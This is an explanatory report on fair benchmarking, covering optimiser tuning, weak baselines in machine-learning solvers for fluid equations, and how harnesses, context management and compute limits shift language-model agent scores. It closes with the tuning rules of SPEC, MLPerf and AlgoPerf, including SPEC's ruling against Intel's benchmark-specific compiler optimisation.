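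Small tuning errors can also reverse the order of the new optimisers. Doubling Soap's learning rate on one 520-million-parameter model eliminated its advantage over a rival, Mars. Lion, an optimiser that uses less memory than AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts one of them at a disadvantage. The time of comparison also matters, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and an optimiser with lower error halfway through may fall behind as they do so.

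The finding that the speedup shrinks with model size is less certain than the finding that the claims of a twofold speedup fail. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues used predicted settings, which they checked with a full search only for AdamW and only on the smallest amount of text. If the predicted settings were slightly worse for Muon than for AdamW, Muon's true speedup would be larger than 1.1 times. Their formula for the error predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is nearly six times the size of the largest model they trained. The makers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a version of Muon.

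Changing one setting at a time could also have missed better combinations of settings for any of the optimisers, as it would have for the storage choices in IBM's GPU program.

Other careful comparisons gave partly different results. In AlgoPerf, a competition with its own tuning rules, matrix-based optimisers also beat AdamW. But in a 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, Mars and another optimiser, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this difference to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are good at averaging out noise. On larger models, Semenov and colleagues also used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models without retuning, while Wen and colleagues found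 that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. This is only one side's explanation, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation of the difference initial. If it is right, there may be no general ranking of optimisers, because the best batch size depends on how many chips a laboratory has.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

The baseline can also come from outside machine learning. Engineers simulate the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary in space and time. Conventional programs solve these equations step by step on a grid. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster.

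*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two rules for a fair comparison between a machine-learning method and a conventional one. The methods must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient for the equation being solved. A paper that breaks either rule has a weak baseline.

Researchers often break the rule of comparing at equal accuracy without noticing. They run a conventional program on a fine grid to produce training data, train a network to imitate it, and report how much faster the network is. But the network is less accurate, and the conventional program can also trade accuracy for speed. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling the width of the cells leaves a quarter as many to compute, and the program can often take time steps twice as long, so it finishes in about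 an eighth of the time. The same method of comparison would count this as an eightfold speedup, even though only the grid and time step changed.

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method at solving a fluid-related equation. Of these, 60 (79%) had a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 appeared fair. When they were unsure whether an article met a rule for fair comparison, they generally counted it as met, so the true share of weak baselines may be higher. Articles with fair baselines tended to claim smaller improvements.

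They then repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the conventional method came out ahead of the neural network. These are four of the ten:

| Equation | Speed of the network in the original article | Speed of the network against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times as fast | 7 times as fast |
| Transport of a substance by a flow | 24 times as fast | 10 times slower |
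| Simplified flow in one dimension | 22 to 75 times as fast | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson equation in two dimensions | 12 times as fast | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the third row, the stronger baseline is the same conventional method with one setting changed. It approximates the solution with simpler curves, of order 9 instead of 28. For the Poisson equation, which engineers use to find the pressure in a flow, the stronger baseline is a different algorithm. Choosing it takes knowledge of numerical methods that machine-learning researchers often lack. McGreivy and Hakim add that even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be fastest. They also criticise their colleagues in numerical analysis for publishing too few benchmarks for outsiders to consult.

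The ten articles are not a random sample. McGreivy and Hakim focused on frequently cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, and conventional methods may do less well on complicated ones. They reviewed only fluid-related equations, so the 79% figure doesn't apply to machine learning in science generally. On the other hand, the published speeds leave out the time needed to produce training data and train the network, which matters to a user with only a few problems to solve.

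The review also shows how selective reporting adds to the effect of weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a technique known to be much slower than conventional methods at this task. Only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed their method was faster. A reader of the abstracts would therefore see mostly favorable speed comparisons, even if every stated number were correct.

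### Is ease of tuning a merit?

Inventors can defend an untuned baseline by pointing out that many users don't tune either. If a new method works well immediately and the old one needs a week of trials, the new one is better for those users. Lucic and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They gave each model the same number of trials, which favoured models with fewer hyperparameters, and they call this fair because people looking for good settings see the same advantage. Schneider and colleagues also count ease of tuning as a relevant property of an optimiser.

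This is a good argument about budgets, but it doesn't justify most of the comparisons above, because researchers had usually tuned the new method and not the old one. To show that a method needs little tuning, researchers have to test it with little tuning. For example, they could run it with default settings against a baseline tuned over many trials, and a win would be impressive. A tuned new method that beats an untuned baseline may need just as much tuning as the baseline does.

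Ease of tuning also has little value by itself. Teja S and colleagues imagine an optimiser that gives the same poor result with every setting, which nobody would want even though it needs no tuning. A claim that one method is easier to tune therefore needs expected-best curves for both methods, from a single trial up to the point where they level off. Readers can then see how much less tuning the easier method requires and how much performance users give up by choosing it.

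The ranges of settings have to be fixed before the test, preferably using other tasks, because a narrow range around the best settings makes any method look easy to tune. Teja S and colleagues don't fully meet this standard, because they derived their ranges from preliminary searches on largely the same tasks that they used for the comparison. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) instead divided 1,162 training tasks into halves, compiled a list of good settings for Adam from one half, and found that trying the listed settings was much more efficient than random search on the other half. This also suggests that a method can become easier to tune without any change to the method itself, since someone who has the list needs fewer trials.

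In a similar test, Lucic and colleagues chose narrow hyperparameter ranges on pictures of clothing, then allowed 50 trials within those ranges on the other image collections. The ranges carried over well for the older non-saturating GAN and less well for WGAN, although WGAN had the lower average error after the wide search. This gives users some reason to prefer the non-saturating GAN when they have little time for tuning and WGAN when they have plenty.

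An old method is easy to use partly because of its age. Thousands of people have used Adam, and its recommended settings reflect what they learned. A comparison for ordinary users should count this experience, just as it should count the years of practice behind laptop B's video program. But a researcher who wants to know which algorithm is better in principle should leave it out, because a new method might become equally easy after a few years of use.

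For large language models, ease of tuning mostly means that settings found on small models still work on big ones, because the final training run is too expensive to repeat dozens of times. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Four of AdamW's settings needed new values as the model or the amount of text grew: the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the length of the initial warm-up period. Muon needed a new value only for the learning rate. This could be an advantage for Muon even where its speedup is small, though the team got its good results by tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the network.

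## How prompts, harnesses and compute budgets change a language model's score

The people who test a trained language model choose its prompt, its tools, how much of its earlier work it can see, how many times it may retry and how much computing it may use. Each choice can change the score even though the model stays the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

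Evaluators don't always put the same effort into every model. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the others, according to Starace. METR treats its results as lower bounds on what the models can do, but the results for those two models may be closer to their full ability than the results for the rest.

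### Prompts and answer formats

A prompt contains the instructions for the model's task and for how to write its answer. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each program uses a differently worded prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are, range from 0 to 1. The average score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. Scores from repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much, so the differences may be due to chance.

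The form of the question can affect the score more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. Without the list, they scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. The gaps partly reflect different scoring methods, because a simple program read the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones.

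A harness can change the prompt without the tester noticing. The map-reduce harness in the same study splits a question into parts and sends them to several copies of the model. Most copies did not receive the list of answers. Measured safety fell by an average of 7.3 points across four benchmarks under map-reduce, while two harnesses that kept the question whole changed it by less than 2 points.

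### Tools

An extra tool can let a model solve more tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, where adding one search tool raised several models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. Removing tools can also help. The same paper mentions a report by the software company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it cut the number of tools from 15 to 2.

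A tool can also lead a model to use a worse method. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In a harness called CORE-Agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a graph in 56% of runs. In OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, it did so in 1% of runs and otherwise mostly used the program's output. Across all models, reading a graph gave the right answer 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

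### Context management and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so its only information about earlier steps is what the harness includes in the current request. The length of a request is limited, so the harness has to leave something out on a long task. In some of Starace's runs, for example, the harness dropped the oldest tool results once the text passed 200,000 tokens.

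What the harness kept had a very large effect on GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. An agent gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goals by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), so it needs what it learned from earlier moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for the model in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

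| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chose to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

TNW reports that on 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that the model solved in both harnesses, the higher-scoring adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. This is probably because the model didn't have to work out again what it had already discovered.

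OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public ranking got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large benefit from this kind of context management when it tested Astra.

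The start of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the new model's 99.9% score. Many reports, including one by TNW, then compared that score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. A score for Sol with the adapter would be useful. If the threefold gain that OpenAI reported applied to Sol's 7.8%, Sol would reach roughly 23%, so Astra would be far ahead in either harness.

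As ARC Prize describes the adapter, neither of its features gives the model information about the games, so 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with OpenAI's software. Comparing that score with another company's score from the standard harness would be unfair, like comparing a chip tuned with its maker's library to one running ordinary code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

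### When the harness does the work

A harness can also retry a failed step, check an answer or submit the result without calling the model. This usually raises scores, but it can hide real differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in the ComtradeBench benchmark. The agent must collect pages of trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. The original harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates, moved on to the next page and submitted the records.

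Claude and Kimi, models from two different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100. A script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program was also faulty. It checked the form of the records but not their content, so it gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

The researchers then left these decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had been practically tied now scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Neither change alone separated them. The two models that scored zero may have failed at copying out the whole list of records, which the new version also required, rather than at handling the service's faults.

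### Token limits and machine resources

A token limit that is too low can cut a model off before it answers. Epoch AI found that the larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, but some companies hosting the model set lower limits. One provider also ignored the requested reasoning level, so the low, medium and high settings gave the same performance. Epoch AI found more such faults with a newly released model than with an established one. A comparison soon after a release may therefore understate the new model's ability.

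The benefit of a larger budget depends on how much room for improvement is left. On Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI solved 36 of 39 tasks at the lowest reasoning level, 37 at the next and 38 at the two highest. More reasoning could have added at most three solved tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how much a larger budget would help on harder tasks.

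Time limits have a similar effect. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on the same benchmark and found that the agent had run out of time in 17 of them. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed a technical fault and calculated the right answer, but the 45-minute limit passed before the harness collected it.

When an agent writes and runs programs, the computer it works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated this amount as a strict limit and stopped any task that exceeded it even briefly. The company reran the benchmark with the same model, harness and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

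| Resources allowed | Tasks that failed because of the system |
|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The model's success rate hardly changed as resources increased to three times the recommended amount, because most of the tasks that the system had stopped would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must also have let the model solve tasks in ways it couldn't before. The total gain from the strictest setting to the most generous was 6 points.

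In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large collection of software, which exceeds a strict memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the calculation from scratch and need little memory. A strict limit therefore favours the second approach and could change which of two models ranks higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times as much memory, scores rose by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each of which the model attempted ten times. Anthropic repeated the main test with several of its own models and found gains of different sizes, but it did not test other companies' models as carefully.

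### Three harnesses on one set of questions

Leaderboard results usually differ in several of these ways at once. Controlled experiments try to change only the harness. Starace's experiment used GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The experiment combined five models with three harnesses and gave each pair three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

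The simplest harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second harness has the same model plan the work, carry it out and rate its own progress in separate roles. The third has the model first write a complete plan without using tools, then follow it. Starace published the hypotheses and most of the method before collecting the data.

The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst harness on Level 2. A software fault interrupted many attempts by the three Claude models, so Starace calculated the results twice, once counting those attempts as wrong and once excluding them.

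| Model | Gap in points, faulty attempts counted as wrong | Gap in points, faulty attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the harness that has separate roles, the largest gap at 28 points. Counting the interrupted attempts as wrong understates that harness's score, because the fault was unrelated to the quality of its answers. But leaving them out may overstate it. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may contain fewer of the questions that needed a lot of browsing. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

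Differences in tools also weaken every comparison with ReAct. That harness had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and an editor, so part of the 28 points may come from the tools. The two harnesses with identical tools still produced different scores for some models. On Level 2, Gemini answered 86.0% of the questions with the complete plan and 75.2% with the separate roles.

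Of the experiment's 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level had attempts missing. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, although many users would leave it on. A harness that makes the model plan might help less if the model already reasons before it acts. The questions and answers are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

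Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness. With the faulty attempts left out, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, all the gaps were large, and Opus had the largest. Stronger models may need less help with tasks that are easy for them, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the harness to stop affecting scores on difficult ones.

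### Similar scores with different costs and different solved tasks

The effect on scores was much smaller in a second experiment. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming and system tasks, with the same task instructions and nearly the same prompts throughout.

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
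|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, the harness changed the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from chance variation with 50 tasks. The paper's counts of solved tasks also differ slightly between its tables. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between Goose and OpenCode.

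The factor of 40 may partly reflect differences in how the programs count tokens. OpenHands and OpenCode report every token sent to the model, including repeated text, but Goose reports only a total. With Qwen, that total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's figure seems too low for a program that sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. OpenHands and OpenCode, which count tokens in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

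Vats and Golev, however, cite an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which two harnesses differed by a factor of 65 in input tokens and by 5.7 points in score. If harnesses differ this much, giving each one the same token limit would strongly favor those that use fewer tokens. A limit of 300,000 tokens per task would stop OpenCode about halfway through an average run with Qwen, while an average Goose run would finish.

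Equal scores can also conceal different abilities. These are some of Nadgir and colleagues' results on the 39 CORE-Bench tasks:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The model maker's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. It therefore failed only one task in both harnesses, and a user who could choose the better harness for each task would solve 38. The harness may not explain all 12 differences, because Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in OpenCode, and two runs of the same harness might also disagree on some tasks.

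GPT-5.4's results are harder to attribute to chance. At the same reasoning level, it solved 37 tasks in Codex CLI and 20 in CORE-Agent. Someone who tested models only in CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.6 is almost twice as good as GPT-5.4 at these tasks. In OpenCode, with GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning level, their scores differ by one task.

Judging from the logs, the difference in scores may come from how agents responded when the original code failed. Agents that found the cause and repaired it succeeded 95.2% of the time, while those that rewrote the code from scratch succeeded 67.8% of the time. Agents chose a direct repair in 82% of cases in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. They may have rewritten code more often on harder tasks, but the difference in success rates remained on the 26 tasks where both methods occurred.

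### Does the harness matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that it often does, if the tasks are long and the models are about equally capable. Its experiment combined three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness could not recover from errors. The improved one shortened the text sent to the model and retried failed tools, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

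| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The design favoured this result, because the researchers chose models with similar scores on an existing ranking and harnesses that ranged from very basic to elaborate. With three models of very different ability and three competent harnesses, the choice of model could easily have mattered more than the choice of harness.

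Switching harnesses changed the order of two models in six of the nine possible comparisons, but this is weak evidence that the harness determines which model is better. With 100 tasks, chance can produce differences of several points. The better harnesses also helped all three models by similar amounts. Adding each model's average advantage to each harness's average score predicts all nine scores to within 2.3 points.

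This common benefit matters a great deal if people test two models in different harnesses, but hardly at all if they use the same one. The paper gives an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In a harness designed for software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of tasks and GPT-5 solved 46%. In a general-purpose harness, both scored 34 points lower, at 34% and 12%, so Claude still led by 22 points. But comparing Claude in the general-purpose harness with GPT-5 in the software-repair one would have put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points.

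Whether rankings survive a change of harness therefore depends on how unevenly the harness helps different models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this from about 30,000 recorded attempts, mostly from the same leaderboard. On a benchmark with many tasks, their measure of agreement between two harnesses is approximately

agreement = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(match))

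*V*(model) is the variance across models after each model's ability is averaged over harnesses. *V*(match) is the variance that arises because some models suit a particular harness better than others. A harness that helps every model equally adds nothing to *V*(match), so it does not lower agreement.

Suppose *V*(match) is 1. If the models differ widely and *V*(model) is 4, agreement is 0.8, and two harnesses will mostly rank the models the same way. If the models are close and *V*(model) is 0.25, agreement between the same two harnesses is only 0.2. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because some compare a wide range of models and others compare only the best few.

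Hardy and colleagues' estimates of agreement ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, in which agents use websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on the original version of CORE-Bench. Both are uncertain because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses. The high agreement on CORE-Bench is compatible with the sharp drop in GPT-5.4's score under one of Nadgir and colleagues' harnesses, because a harness can preserve the broad order of many models and still misplace some near the top. The CORE-Bench estimate covers 34 models and reasoning levels, while the later experiment compared three of the strongest models on a corrected set of tasks.

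Across the nine benchmarks from the leaderboard, the data don't show whether models or harnesses account for more of the variation in overall scores. Harnesses seem to have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solves (84% probability). This fits the case of Opus 4.5, whose two equal scores came from solving partly different tasks.

Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because every new task would still run in the same few harnesses. Rankings of complete agents, each a model with its harness, were already reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents reliably and still be a poor guide to how their underlying models compare.

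Other evidence suggests that rankings stay fairly stable when the harness changes. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made exact scores hard to predict but largely preserved the order of the agents. In Gringras' safety tests, the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. Many of those tests consist of single questions, so a harness has fewer opportunities to affect the result than in a long programming task. The same harness can also have opposite effects on different models, which the small average does not show. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

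The harness plausibly matters more than the model among a few leading models with similar abilities, especially on long tasks and when one harness is much weaker than another, but not when the models differ widely in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, context management raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in the standard harness raised the score by 55.

### Cost per success

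Because a harness changes both the price of an attempt and its chance of success, the cheapest agent per attempt may not be the cheapest way to get work done. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost per success is therefore

cost per success = *c* / *p*

Suppose agent A costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while agent B costs $0.90 and succeeds 75% of the time.

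| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Success rate | 20% | 75% |
| Cost per success | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Cost per success if checking each attempt costs $1 | $6.50 | $2.53 |

Agent A costs a third as much as Agent B per attempt but 25% more per success. The last row adds the cost of having a person check whether each attempt worked, which makes failures more expensive and widens B's advantage. Cost per success is a single number, so a buyer who needs a minimum success rate still needs the Pareto front of cost and accuracy.

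Starace found such a reversal on the easier GAIA questions with the ReAct harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower price per token than Claude Opus 4.7, but it cost $0.44 per correct answer, compared with $0.24 for Opus, because it used more tokens and got fewer answers right. On the harder questions, the cost per correct answer ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with the complete plan to $1.20 for Sonnet with separate roles. Excluding the attempts affected by the software fault lowers Sonnet's figure to $0.97. Starace calculated these costs from recorded tokens and published prices, so they may differ from the actual bills.

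The formula is less reliable for a single task because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent with a 20% success rate may solve the same fifth of the tasks every time. Its cost per success across the benchmark is then still *c*/*p*, but more attempts at the other tasks would fail.

Unequal elicitation can change this ranking too. If agent A's developers improve its harness so that A costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, its cost per success falls from $1.50 to $1.00, below B's.

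## Benchmark rules that limit or disclose tuning

In most of the comparisons so far, the researchers decided how hard to tune each side. Some public benchmarks have rules for this. SPEC CPU tests processors, MLPerf tests machine-learning hardware and AlgoPerf tests methods of training neural networks, and their rules on tuning differ.

### SPEC's base and peak scores

SPEC distributes its CPU benchmarks as source code, so testers have to compile the programs and choose the compiler's options, called flags. SPEC's rules for its 2026 suites define two scores. For the base score, testers must use the same flags for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. This score is meant for users who want good performance but don't want to spend time tuning individual programs. For the optional peak score, testers may choose flags for each program separately. They may also run a program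 on practice data first and let the compiler use the recorded behaviour to optimise it.

In a SPEC (2024) result for a server with two Intel Xeon chips, the extra tuning raised the overall score by 4.5%, from 537 (base) to 561 (peak). The score for gcc, a compiler used as a test program, rose by 27%, and the scores for two other programs rose by 14% and 5%. The remaining seven programs gained nothing.

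SPEC's rules don't limit how long a tester may search for good flags, even for the base score. They explicitly allow this search, which SPEC calls flag mining. Testers must disclose the flags they used and every other setting that affects performance, so that others can reproduce the result, but they don't have to disclose how many combinations they tried.

### The Intel compiler case

Common flags also can't stop a company from building an optimisation for one test program into the compiler itself. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler contained such an optimisation for xalancbmk, a program in the 2017 suites that converts XML documents to HTML. According to a note on one affected result (SPEC, 2023), the compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability".

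Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that over 2,600 results now carry this note. SPEC kept the results in its database for historical reference but said it would publish no more that used the optimisation. ServeTheHome found the note on a result for a Dell server, so the ruling also affected machines sold by companies other than Intel.

The note doesn't state how much the optimisation sped up xalancbmk. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, so doubling the speed of one program would raise it by about 7% (a factor of 2^(1/10)), more than the Xeon server gained from all its peak tuning.

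The 2026 rules ban such a method as a "benchmark special". Examples include methods that respond to the name of a SPEC program or that rely on a compiler containing part of the program's code. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, based on the medians of ten runs with and without it. If both sides prove their case, or neither does, SPEC applies more subjective criteria, such as whether the method would plausibly take effect in other programs.

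The 1.75% threshold is low. An optimisation that made a SPEC program 50% faster and one other program 2% faster would meet it, although most users would gain nothing.

SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes testers are honest. Its CPU committee reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website. SPEC (2026) lists Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia as members, and these companies have the expertise and a motive to look for faults in one another's results. Even so, SPEC had published thousands of results before it ruled against the Intel optimisation.

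### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes tests of how fast a system can train a model to a required quality. In the benchmark's closed division, companies must use a model mathematically identical to the reference version, with the same optimiser and data processing, and may change only some hyperparameters. In the open division, they may use a different model and training method but must keep the same data and quality measure.

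Tests of trained models have the same two divisions. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open results are generally not comparable with each other or with closed ones. For the version for very small devices, *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) says that companies in the closed division may store a trained model's weights at lower precision, which saves memory and time, but may not retrain the model. A chip whose low precision makes the model inaccurate without retraining would therefore do badly in the closed division, even if its customers were willing to retrain the model.

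The closed division requires companies to run the same calculation but lets them improve the code that performs it. A company with more engineers can write faster kernels and reduce the time that chips spend waiting for data from one another.

A larger company can also afford more hyperparameter trials. When many chips train a model together, each usually processes a share of every batch, so adding chips works best with a larger batch. But with a larger batch, the model may not reach the required accuracy until someone finds new hyperparameter settings. Tim Rogers and Mahmoud Khairy of Purdue University, writing on Computer Architecture Today in 2021, say that small companies struggle to pay for this search. Competitors release their settings before the deadline for others to use, which Rogers and Khairy consider helpful but not enough to remove the larger companies' advantage. Borrowed settings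 may not suit a system with a different batch size, and they don't speed up slow kernels.

Many companies don't submit MLPerf results, or spend less time on them, because their engineers are working on customers' problems. A chip's absence from MLPerf is therefore weak evidence that it is slow.

### AlgoPerf's limits on tuning

AlgoPerf treats the tuning procedure as part of the method under test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes the benchmark's design, in which entrants compete to train several models to a target accuracy as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. They control the optimiser, batch size and selection of training data, but can't change the models.

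Under the external tuning rules, an entrant supplies one set of hyperparameter ranges for all the tasks. The organisers draw five settings from these ranges, train with each, and count only the fastest time. They repeat this from different random starting points and take the median. Under the self-tuning rules, the method gets no separate trials, and any tuning it does counts towards its training time.

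The score rewards reliability as well as speed. An entry that takes *r* times as long as the fastest entry on a task earns (4 − *r*)/3, or nothing if it takes more than four times as long or misses the target. An entry that is fastest on one task, takes 2.5 times as long as the fastest on another and misses the target on a third earns 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.5.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, won under external tuning and trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a relative of Adam called NAdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning. It was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline and was the only entry to beat it. These averages are rough because Kasimbeg and colleagues counted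 a failed run as reaching the target exactly at the time limit.

The self-tuning winner was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although the baseline had five trials per task and the winner had one. Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than the self-tuning winner on the seven tasks that those two both completed.

The organisers had to equalise the software's speed before equal trials could give a meaningful comparison. Entrants could use either the JAX or the PyTorch programming framework, and the same task could initially run up to 60% slower in PyTorch. The team reduced most of these gaps to within 12%.

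AlgoPerf limits trials during the test, but entrants can prepare for as long as they like. To discourage them from tuning too closely to the known tasks, the first competition included hidden variations of those tasks, but its organisers concluded that the benefit did not justify the resources required. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that two self-tuning entries in the next round scored 0.285 and 0.423, although both used Muon. Most of the difference came from better hyperparameters and the rest from faster software.

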